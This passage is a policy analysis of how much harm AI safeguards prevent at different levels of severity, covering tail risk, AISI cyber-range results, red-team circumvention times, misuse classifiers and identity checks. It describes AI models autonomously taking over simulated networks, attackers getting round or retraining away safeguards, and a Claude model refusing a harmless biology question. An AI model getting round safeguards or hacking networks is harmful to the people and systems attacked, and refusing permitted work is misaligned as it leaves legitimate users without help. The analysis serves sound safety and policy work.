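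The deadliest of these attacks took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of violent content but had not told the police. The company missed a chance to warn someone, but these facts do not show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly.

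The four attacks killed ten people besides the attackers. Valued at $14.2 million per life, those deaths amount to $142 million, about a sixth of the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 alone. AI contributed only part of that harm, since all four attackers could have obtained guns and bomb recipes without it. Chatbots are now so widely used that some attackers will have used one whether or not it helped them, just as earlier attackers used search engines.

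The count is incomplete, because the public learns of a chatbot's role only when investigators search an attacker's devices and disclose what they find. Even so, the ten documented deaths are far fewer than the 12,000 a year in Righetti's scenario. AI's contribution to those ten deaths is uncertain, and the 12,000 figure comes from a model of attacks that nobody has carried out. An office that counts only documented deaths will always favour safeguards against conventional violence, because a short record makes a heavy-tailed risk look small.

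### Hacking skills that serve both kinds of attack

An AI system that can break into a company's network may help one attacker steal money or another cut off a city's electricity. Both need to get in, obtain passwords, move between machines and take control of the important ones. A ransomware gang then locks the files and demands payment, while a saboteur tries to reach the computers that run physical equipment.

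Ordinary crime can also cause a large disruption by accident. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a fuel pipeline that supplied much of the US East Coast, and restarting it took several days. The company paid $4.4 million, according to *Who Pays?*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The attackers wanted only money, and the size of the ransom would class this as a common crime, but it had the effects of an attack on infrastructure.

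GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on the American power grid, which finds that a catastrophic attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid, which was equivalent to roughly 280,000 people losing power for six hours. Besides breaking into a network, the attackers would need to understand the equipment, damage or disable it at many sites, and stop engineers from restoring power.

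The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the shared part of the skill. Its *cyber ranges* are simulated networks that an AI system tries to take over without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that a newer version later completed it in six of ten attempts. That version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system.

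By December, models could do much more. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run on the institute's hardest range, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that, after the results came out, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

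These results make part of SaferAI's work out of date. In the scenario of sabotage at a large infrastructure site, the simulated experts assumed that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins. They expected the danger to rise once AI could give such help, which it now can, judging by Zero Energy.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. As Thesis9 points out, a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. A real security team might notice the intruder and disconnect it.

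Even a perfectly realistic range would give only the probability of success against one kind of network, which is one of the four factors in expected harm. The cost of a run adds a little information about a second factor, how often criminals try, because a price of $50 an attempt will hardly limit them. A range cannot show how many people would misuse such a model, which targets they would choose or how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues use an earlier range as evidence in their cyber model, but warn that it does not directly estimate how often real cybercrime succeeds. Their model also holds the harm per successful attack constant, so AI cannot give the severity distribution a heavier tail within any one type of attack.

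An office comparing safeguards should count a control on AI help with hacking on both sides of the severity threshold, because it addresses both ordinary cybercrime and catastrophic attacks. Suppose that AI adds $20 billion a year to losses from ordinary cybercrime and that a catastrophic attack on a power grid would cost $1 trillion. If AI raises the annual chance of the grid attack by 0.1 percentage points, it adds $1 billion a year in expected harm, so nearly all of the case for the control comes from ordinary crime. The grid attack would contribute as much as ordinary crime only if AI raised its annual chance by 2 percentage points. Ordinary crime would make up an even larger share of the case if the control worked less well against the most skilled attackers.

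## How much harm safeguards remove at each level of severity

In the worked example, the worst-case safeguard removed 40% of the harm above the threshold (w) and the frequent-harm safeguard removed 10% of the harm below it (f), but both numbers were invented. Most evidence about real AI safeguards comes from forecasts, companies' tests of their own models, and assumed values. More of it concerns w than f, even though common crimes are much easier to count.

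### From delay to risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary company whose AI model could help people cause large-scale harm. It treats safeguards as a source of delay. Attackers need time to get round them, and some give up.

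Their uplift model gives expected annual harm as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) q(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the probability that an attacker who works for time t succeeds, and q(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral is therefore the average probability of success.

The company calculates R for a world without its AI model, a world with the model but no safeguards, and a world with both. Experts on the threat estimate p(t) for the first two cases, using tests of what the model can do. For the third, the company pays a *red team*, people who try to get round the safeguards, and records how long they need to get answers to a set of harmful requests. It then adds that time to the estimate for the model without safeguards, so an attacker who would have had a 10% chance of success after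 three months reaches 10% only after three months plus the time spent getting round the safeguards.

A simplified example shows how this produces a value for w. Suppose an attack takes 24 months of work without AI and six months with an unguarded model, and that everyone who works long enough succeeds. Righetti assumed that half the attackers give up each time the required effort doubles. Of 1,000 people who would work for one month, about 42 would last for 24 months and 167 for six, so the unguarded model adds 125 successful attacks. If evading the safeguards takes another six months, 83 people last the full year and the model adds only about 42 attacks, so the safeguards remove two-thirds of the harm that AI adds. If evasion takes only two weeks, they remove 10%. If it takes 18 months or more, they remove all of it, because attackers would do just as well without the model.

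Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and only attempts that take more than two weeks. They use a single average for damage, so a safeguard in their model removes the same fraction of harm at every level of severity. The model can help estimate w for one type of attacker, but it cannot show whether w falls as attacks get larger.

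The method suits slow, difficult attacks best. Clymer and colleagues warn that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, or when harm follows quickly. Much fraud fits that description, which may be one reason nobody has offered a similar estimate of f.

A value of w can also become outdated. In one simulation, someone finds a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. With the example parameters, annual risk takes three months to pass the company's limit, because novices still need time to carry out an attack. Clymer and colleagues give the company one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

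### Forecasts of what safeguards would do to epidemic risk

The most direct estimate of w comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4% if two measures were also in place. The first was a requirement that leading AI models stay closed, so that nobody outside the company can download them, together with protection against attempts to get round their refusals. The second was a legal requirement in major economies that companies making synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders.

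Based on these medians, the two measures together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or 89%. In the worked example, raising w from 40% to 89% would raise the break-even tail index from 1.35 to 1.50, so the worst-case safeguard would rank higher even at the tail index of 1.4 found in the main terrorism record.

The 89% is probably too high for an office to use. DNA screening also hinders attackers who never use AI, so part of the reduction may be in risk that AI did not add. The 89% is also a single estimate for all epidemics above 100,000 deaths, and the measures might work much less well against one that kills 50 million. Finally, the experts were imagining an AI that is extremely helpful to novices. After seeing the results of the laboratory trial with novices, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the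 core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If AI adds less risk than the experts assumed, removing 89% of it prevents fewer deaths.

The experts also assumed that governments would adopt the measures and make them work. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial DNA providers would have to screen their orders to reduce risk meaningfully. Two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved this, and tests have shown that a determined buyer can get hazardous sequences from firms that screen badly or not at all. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* adds that a fixed list of dangerous sequences will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. This weakness matters most in the far tail, since Righetti's deadliest scenario involves newly discovered viruses.

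Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. Anterola and colleagues point out that the chance of completing such a step is one minus the chance that every route fails. If two routes each work 20% of the time, at least one works 36% of the time. A safeguard that completely closes one route lowers the chance from 36% to 20%, a 44% reduction.

Experts on AI policy were less hopeful about new laws. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American specialists in early 2025 to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as most promising, and mandatory audits and standards as among the least promising. However, they were judging rules for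 AI developers, and the voluntary approach already has a poor record among DNA firms.

RAND, the American research organisation where Romanosky and colleagues work, published another report in August 2026 on nine strategies against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, the strategies are meant to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from trying. RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence as well as response. It also recommends protecting some biological tools and datasets. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggested giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the data most open to misuse, although such restrictions could slow research.

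Guerra argues for layers of safeguards that reinforce one another. Four layers that each independently stop half of all novices would together stop 94% of them. If each layer stops only one in ten well-funded expert groups, the four together would stop 34% of those groups. Layers help against both, but a figure measured on novices would greatly overstate the protection against experts.

### How far exposure to hacking tools would have to fall

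For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable amount of harm. They estimate that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses if anyone could use it. They define *exposure* as the harm under a given form of access divided by the harm under public access. Exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, and to 0.74% to keep it below $500 million.

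Anterola and colleagues assumed the number of attacks, their success rates and the effect of each form of access. The result also scales with the total cost of cybercrime, for which they use Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion. If the true total were $100 billion, the low end of the estimate's 90% interval, the required exposure would be about 7% instead of 1.5%. The $1 billion benchmark comes from state laws that apply it to a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues describe their percentages as targets for an audit and do not claim that any existing safeguard meets them. A safeguard that removed 95% of the added harm would still leave $3.4 billion a year.

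The same calculation comes closest to an estimate of f. About 73% of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, where defenders also use AI. Anterola and colleagues tested what would happen if AI-assisted defence removed 25%, 50% or 75% of this harm. The last column below extends their calculation to the exposure each case would require.

| Share of harm from common crime removed by defenders' AI | Remaining harm added by AI, per year | Exposure needed to stay below $1 billion |
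|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| 25% | $55.5 billion | 1.8% |
| 50% | $43.1 billion | 2.3% |
| 75% | $30.7 billion | 3.3% |
| 100% | $18.3 billion | 5.5% |

These percentages are test values rather than measurements, so an office could justify almost any f between zero and 75%. Even if safeguards prevented all harm from common crime, the target for the remaining harm would be hard to meet.

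Meeting the target would be weak evidence of protection against the worst attacks. Anterola and colleagues assume AI adds only about $0.25 billion a year in harm through the most capable attackers, such as those who disrupt critical infrastructure. Controls with no effect on that group could still keep the total below $1 billion by cutting all other harm to 1.1% of its public level. An office that wants to know w for catastrophic attacks has to ask for it separately.

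### What misuse classifiers cost

A *classifier* here is a small AI system that reads conversations with a larger model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to computing and refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

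The fall in successful attempts from 86% to 4.4% does not give a value of w, because an attacker can try again and one success may be enough. The fall in cost is easier to use. If computing were the only expense, the newer classifier would cost about a twenty-fourth as much as the old one. If the two safeguards in the worked example had cost the same before, this saving alone would raise the break-even tail index from 1.35 to about 2, so a cheap enough worst-case safeguard can be worth buying even if the tail is fairly thin.

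Refusals are probably the larger drawback, and an average across all users doesn't show whom they affect most. If one harmless request in 1,000 came from biological research, a refusal rate of one in 2,000 could mean refusing half of those researchers' requests. Anthropic's safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, placed most of the burden on biology. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that they initially passed almost every biology question to an older, less capable model. The company accepted many false alarms because its tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be weapon maker significant help. Harmless and dangerous biology are also hard to tell apart, since developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced new rules that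 reduced these diversions by about 85%.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how a molecular biologist asked several models about a method for preparing patient samples for DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading models that anyone can download all answered, and the biologist scored two of their answers at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of the 85% answers cost five cents. In this case, the safeguard inconvenienced an honest user and withheld only information that was freely available.

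### Why safeguards may fail against the largest attacks

An earlier section modelled a safeguard whose effect weakens as severity rises. Capable attackers are the main reason to expect this. They can spend longer looking for a way round a safeguard, and some can pass an identity check because they work in a laboratory. They also need less help, so withholding an answer delays them less. If they are the people most able to kill on a large scale, a safeguard can stop most attacks and still leave most of the harm.

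Suppose novices carry out 95 of every 100 attacks and experts carry out the other five, and that an expert's attack does 100 times as much harm as a novice's. That gap is at the low end of what one of Righetti's reviewers expected. A safeguard that stops 90% of the novices and 10% of the experts would prevent 86% of attacks but only 23% of the harm. A company that measured its success by the number of attacks stopped would therefore overestimate how much harm it had prevented.

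The value of w could instead rise with the difficulty of an attack, because a complicated attack may require hundreds of questions over several months, which gives a monitoring system more chances to detect it. If each request has an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, ten requests will raise at least one about 10% of the time, and 500 requests more than 99% of the time. But the chances are not really independent, since someone who has learned to make one question look innocent can do the same with the next, or spread the questions over several accounts. No published measurement shows which effect is stronger, so an office should not assume that a result for novices holds for everyone.

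Once people have a copy of a freely downloadable model, the developer cannot monitor their conversations or close their accounts, and they can retrain the model to stop refusing. Anterola and colleagues therefore allow exposure to exceed 100% for such models. If half the attackers in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario could get equally good help from a downloadable model, a w of 89% would fall to about 45%. Capable attackers are the most likely to switch, because running and modifying a large model takes money and skill.

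Downloadable models also weaken safeguards against frequent harms, perhaps even more than those against worst-case harms. Almost any model can write a convincing scam message, so a fraudster refused by one can use another. A company's controls matter most where its model can do something that others cannot. Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5, saying that attackers could not find comparable help with biology elsewhere. That advantage lasts only until a downloadable model catches up. DNA screening, vaccines and secure software keep working whichever model an attacker uses, which is a good reason to spend part of the worst-case budget on them.

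### Safeguards that work at both ends

A filter that recognises questions about dangerous pathogens does not prevent investment scams, and a bank's fraud detection stops payments to criminals but does not prevent anyone from growing a virus.

Account monitoring and identity checks are less specialised. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over many conversations, whether the subject is stolen passwords or virology. If a company closes an account, an identity check makes it harder to open another. Clymer and colleagues suggest having a second red team measure how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, then adding that time to the attacker's schedule.

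In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that identity checks are a better basis for biosecurity than filters, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, with research institutions vouching for their own scientists. Such a system would check users' identity and behaviour as well as what they type, but it would be weakest against a trusted scientist with bad intentions.

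Monitoring can at least reach skilled users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and notes that no law required Anthropic to act. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not establish that Anthropic prevented an attack.

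A safeguard of this type can change the choice in the worked example. Suppose a third option, monitoring and identity checks, costs the same as each of the other two. It removes 20% of the harm above 1,000 deaths, half as much as the worst-case safeguard, and 8% of the harm below that level, slightly less than the frequent-harm safeguard.

| α | Deaths prevented by the worst-case safeguard | Deaths prevented by the frequent-harm safeguard | Deaths prevented by monitoring and identity checks |
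|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,776 | 406 | 1,713 |
| 1.2 | 955 | 361 | 767 |
| 1.3 | 435 | 324 | 477 |
| 1.4 | 222 | 295 | 347 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 270 | 276 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 198 | 162 |

Monitoring and identity checks together prevent more deaths than either of the other two safeguards when the tail index is between about 1.27 and 1.52. This range includes all of Clauset and Woodard's estimate of 1.4 ± 0.1, so officials who disagree about whether the index is 1.3 or 1.5 could still choose the same safeguard. The ranking of the other two safeguards reverses between 1.3 and 1.5. Below about 1.27 and above about 1.52, monitoring and identity checks rank second.

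The agreement depends on monitoring removing a reasonable share of the harm both above and below the threshold. If it removed only 10% of the harm above and 5% of the harm below, one of the specialised safeguards would prevent more deaths at every tail index. The disagreement would also return once the office had paid for monitoring and had to decide how to spend the rest of its budget. Monitoring also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Honest users lose some privacy, and people without standard documents or an institution to vouch for them may lose access.

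## Why expected harm is hard to estimate when the tail is unknown

The tables show how many deaths each safeguard would prevent when the tail index is known. In practice, an office has to work from a short record, a model or experts' guesses, and any of these can make its estimate of expected harm wrong by a factor of ten. Most of the error is in the estimate for the worst-case safeguard.

### Events missing from the record

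Suppose the office in the worked example has a complete record of the 1,000 attacks of the past ten years and uses their average death toll as its estimate of the mean. Over many hypothetical decades, this estimate would be right on average, but it would be too low in most of them.

The largest of n events from a Pareto distribution is typically about n^(1/α) times the minimum, because one event in n exceeds that size. Putting this size into the formula for the tail share gives the part of the mean that comes from even larger events:

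unseen share ≈ n^(−(α − 1)/α).

For 1,000 events, the unseen share is 14% at α = 1.4, 32% at α = 1.2 and 53% at α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, the true mean is 110 deaths per attack, and the worst attack of a typical decade kills about 5,300 people. Attacks up to that size contribute only 51 of the 110 deaths. Most decades therefore have an average well below 110, and a few have an average far above it because they include an enormous attack.

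A longer record reduces the unseen share only slowly. The office would need to record about 3,200 attacks to bring it down to 10% at α = 1.4, a million at α = 1.2 and 100 billion at α = 1.1.

Nearly all of the unseen harm is harm that only the worst-case safeguard could prevent. At both α = 1.4 and α = 1.1, more than 80% of the harm above 1,000 deaths comes from attacks larger than the worst one in a typical decade. An office that judged each safeguard by what it would have prevented in the past ten years would usually estimate the value of the frequent-harm safeguard fairly well but miss most of the value of the worst-case safeguard.

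To check whether a mean is finite, an analyst can divide the largest event by the total of all events and watch the ratio as the record grows. If the mean is finite, the ratio must eventually approach zero. Cirillo and Taleb did not see this happen in their list of 72 epidemics and took that as a sign of an infinite mean. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) points out that for a lognormal, which has a finite mean, the ratio goes to zero only as the number of events grows without limit. 72 epidemics are too few for the check to distinguish a lognormal from a power law with an infinite mean.

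### Error in the tail index

Researchers can avoid the plain average by estimating α first and then calculating the mean as αm/(α − 1). A common tool is the *Hill estimator*, which uses only the k largest events. The analyst divides each of them by the smallest of the k, takes the logarithm and averages the results:

1/α ≈ (1/k) × Σ ln(xᵢ / x_k).

An average logarithm of 0.71, for example, gives an α of 1.4. The standard error of the estimate is roughly α/√k, which at α = 1.4 is 0.14 for 100 attacks and 0.04 for 1,000. Real estimates are less precise. Clauset and Woodard also had to estimate where the power law begins, so their standard error was 0.1 even with nearly 1,000 attacks.

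An error of 0.1 in α can change the mean substantially when α is near 1. With a minimum of ten deaths, the mean rises from 35 to 43 deaths when α falls from 1.4 to 1.3, and from 60 to 110 when α falls from 1.2 to 1.1. At α = 1, the mean is infinite. For small errors, the relative standard error of the mean is about 1/[(α − 1)√k]. Estimating the mean to within 10% therefore requires about 625 attacks at α = 1.4 and 10,000 at α = 1.1.

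Suppose the true index is 1.4 and the office has one year of data, or 100 attacks. Two standard errors either side of 1.4 gives a range of 1.12 to 1.68. Across that range, the worst-case safeguard prevents between 43 and about 2,150 deaths a year, while the frequent-harm safeguard prevents between 236 and 396. After ten years of data, the ranges are 129 to 401 for the worst-case safeguard and 273 to 321 for the frequent-harm safeguard, so the office still cannot tell which is better. To distinguish an index of 1.4 from the break-even value of 1.35 with the same confidence, it would need about 3,000 attacks, or 30 years of data.

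Uncertainty about α also raises the expected harm, because low values of α add more to the mean than high values take away. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the expected death toll is 77 per attack, compared with 60 if α is known to be 1.2. If there is any chance that α is 1 or less, the expected toll is infinite. With an estimate of 1.2 and a standard error of 0.1, that chance is about 2%. An office that averages over every possible value of α will therefore often get an infinite answer unless it sets a ceiling on the death toll.

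### The choice of ceiling

Cirillo and Taleb had this problem with epidemics, since their tail index of 0.62 implies an infinite mean but an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are. They dealt with it by transforming the death tolls:

z = L − H × ln[(H − y) / (H − L)].

Here y is the actual death toll, z is the transformed toll, L is the smallest toll they consider and H is the world population, which they put at 7.7 billion. When y is small compared with H, the transformation barely changes it. The Black Death's toll of 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million. A toll of half the world population becomes 5.3 billion, and z goes to infinity as y approaches H. The transformed tolls therefore have no upper limit, and a curve with an infinite tail can describe them without contradiction. Cirillo and Taleb fitted such a curve to z, converted it back into actual deaths and calculated the mean.

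For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the estimated mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million for the listed epidemics. For epidemics that kill more than 1,000, the correction raises the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million. Both increases account for possible epidemics deadlier than any so far.

(The corrected mean is sensitive to a technical choice. The formula gives about 20 million if the curve's scale parameter is 0.21 million, a value rescaled to describe all 72 epidemics. With 1.17 million, the scale that Cirillo and Taleb estimated for epidemics above 200,000 deaths, it gives about 57 million.)

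Corral objects that nothing about epidemics justifies this transformation. It takes the probability that an unlimited power law gives to death tolls above the world population and moves most of it to tolls close to that population. In the simplified version that gave Corral's mean of 29.9 million deaths, about one in 700 of the large epidemics kills everyone alive, and these contribute 11.5 million deaths to the mean. Corral also varied an exponent in the transformation, using a plain power law. Cirillo and Taleb's version gave a mean of 26.5 million deaths, and three equally arbitrary alternatives gave 20.7, 11.7 and 3.9 million.

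We cannot tell from the historical record which version is right. Most of these curves are almost identical up to a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a list of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. The list would need about 3,500 epidemics to have an even chance. Cirillo and Taleb's list averages one epidemic every 34 years, and at that rate 3,500 would take almost 120,000 years.

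The choice makes a large difference to a budget. In the earlier example with separate rare and common attacks, if each rare attack starts an epidemic that kills 2.7 million people on average, Corral's lowest mean, the break-even rate is one rare attack every 3,600 years. At Corral's highest mean, 29.9 million, it is one every 40,000 years.

### Curves fitted to an expert's interval

When there is no record at all, analysts ask experts for a range. Righetti's 90% interval for deaths per AI-assisted epidemic is 0.1 to 10 million, which leaves a 5% chance of fewer deaths and a 5% chance of more. Many curves fit that interval, and an analyst has to choose one to calculate a mean.

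A lognormal that fits has a median of 1 million deaths. The standard deviation of its logarithm is ln(100)/3.29, or 1.40, so its mean is 2.7 times the median. In a Pareto distribution, the 95th percentile is 19^(1/α) times the 5th. That ratio is 100 here, so α is ln(19)/ln(100), or 0.64, and the mean is infinite unless the death toll has a ceiling. A *log-uniform* distribution gives equal probability to each doubling of the death toll between two limits, which here are 77,000 and 12.9 million.

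| Curve | Mean deaths per epidemic | Share of the mean from epidemics above 10 million deaths | Chance that an epidemic kills more than 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 2.5 million | 23% | None |
| Lognormal | 2.7 million | 40% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Pareto, cut off at 8 billion | 9.7 million | 93% | About 1 in 90 |

All three curves match the expert's interval exactly. They differ in the worst 5% of epidemics, and the expert has said only that each of these kills more than 10 million people. Righetti assumes a Pareto distribution that declines faster above about a million deaths, which gives a mean of 2.5 million. With the full Pareto tail, his first AI scenario would have about 47,000 additional deaths a year instead of 12,000.

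The earlier formula for averaging a lowest, a most likely and a highest value gives the mean of a *PERT distribution*, which has a fixed minimum and maximum. For 0.1, 1 and 10 million deaths that mean is 2.35 million, close to the means of the log-uniform and the lognormal. But the distribution treats the expert's 95th percentile as an absolute maximum, so it rules out more than 10 million deaths, an outcome the expert gave a 1 in 20 chance. It gives even more than 9 million deaths only about a 1 in 20,000 chance. A worst-case safeguard that works only above 10 million deaths would have no value in such a model, whatever the expert believes about the tail.

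Simulation, which Murray and colleagues use, does not solve this problem. More draws give a more accurate mean for the chosen curves, but no evidence about whether those curves have the right tails.

The result can also depend on which quantity the expert estimates. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail while its death toll has no finite mean. Suppose deaths grow exponentially for a time t at a rate that follows an exponential distribution with mean r. The death toll then follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1/(rt). If growth at the average rate would multiply deaths by five, α is about 0.62, the same as Cirillo and Taleb's estimate. Doubling t halves α. An expert could sensibly consider very high growth rates extremely unlikely without realising that this view implies an infinite expected death toll.

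### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance of a process gives our estimates of it heavy tails, even when the process itself has thin ones. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) examines how much people today should give up to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that might be much poorer.

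An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman sets its value at C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.

Suppose first that the logarithm of C, called Y, follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Leaving out any discount for time, the expected value of the extra unit is

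E[e^(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2),

which is always finite.

Now suppose economists don't know s and have to estimate it from n past observations. They begin with a distribution for s that favours no particular scale and update it as they see the data. Some uncertainty about s always remains, so to forecast Y they average over all the normal curves that are still possible, giving more weight to the more likely ones. The result is a Student t-distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has power-law tails.

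In the bad tail, the probability of a given Y falls only as a power of its distance from the mean, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially with that distance. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expected value is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of observations.

The argument also applies to death tolls, where it needs no assumption about risk aversion. A lognormal always has a finite mean, which has made it seem a reassuring alternative to the Pareto, but that mean rises steeply with the standard deviation of the logarithm. If the median is 1 million deaths, the mean is 2.7 million when this standard deviation is 1.4, 7.4 million when it is 2, and 90 million when it is 3. If the office has to estimate the standard deviation in the way Weitzman describes, the probability of large standard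 deviations falls more slowly than the mean rises, and expected deaths are infinite unless the death toll has a ceiling.

Weitzman does not think society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To get a finite answer, he puts a floor under consumption, below which civilisation ends. He links the floor to how much people would pay to make that outcome less likely, by analogy with the value of a statistical life. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if the price of avoiding the catastrophe is 100 times annual consumption, and about 0.1% if the price is 1,000 times. Under the *dismal theorem*, the expected value of the extra unit grows without limit as this price rises, no matter how much data economists have.

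Weitzman grants that the theorem's infinity is easy to remove with a floor, a ceiling or a curve that ends at some point. The theorem matters mainly because the resulting finite answer can depend heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. Corral's range of means for epidemics illustrates the same problem.

### Replies from Nordhaus and Pindyck

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem's conditions are narrow, first in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and then at more length in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Society would then pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 followed by a million zeros. People accept small risks of death every day, so the condition describes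 their preferences poorly.

The tail must also be heavy enough relative to the degree of risk aversion, η. If the probability that consumption falls below a fraction c of its normal level is proportional to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only when η is at least a. Nordhaus estimated a from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the largest declines came from wars and turmoil in commodity prices. His estimate was 4.22 ± 0.16 for all declines of more than about 15%, but only 2.31 ± 0.43 for the 30 largest disasters in a related sample.

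Nordhaus takes 3 as a typical exponent and concludes that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which he considers higher than people's usual risk aversion. Adding one would be correct for a density exponent, but the exponent he plots describes cumulative probability, so the threshold is 3. Economists' estimates of η run from about 1.5 to 4, so his evidence is more compatible with the theorem than he suggests, especially if the largest disasters are the best guide. His evidence also comes from single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and get help from it.

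Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem includes no policy. An infinite expected loss does not make every measure against it infinitely valuable. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would not affect the value of a programme that deflects smaller ones, however much they added to the expected loss. When the tail index was below 1, the earlier model of a safeguard that works less well against larger attacks had the same feature. To rank safeguards, an office needs to know the expected harm each one removes, which can be finite even when total expected harm is infinite.

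Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be heavy but limits how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. Consumption falls as warming rises, so an extra unit becomes more valuable until, at some temperature, its value reaches the limit. He compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution for warming with a Pareto distribution whose tail index is 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The table uses his formulas with η = 2, and an extra unit is worth 1 if there is no warming.

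| Warming at which the value stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the limit is at 5°C, the thin-tailed exponential distribution justifies more spending than the heavy-tailed Pareto, because it makes moderate warming more likely. It gives a 36% chance of more than 2°C, compared with 23% for the Pareto. Pindyck concludes that knowing whether a tail is heavy is not enough to decide how much to spend.

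He adds that climate change is only one of several possible catastrophes, including nuclear and biological terrorism and a highly contagious virus. If there were 12 and society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each one considered alone, the total would be 120% of its income. An argument that justifies almost unlimited spending on every catastrophe cannot be used to divide a budget between them.

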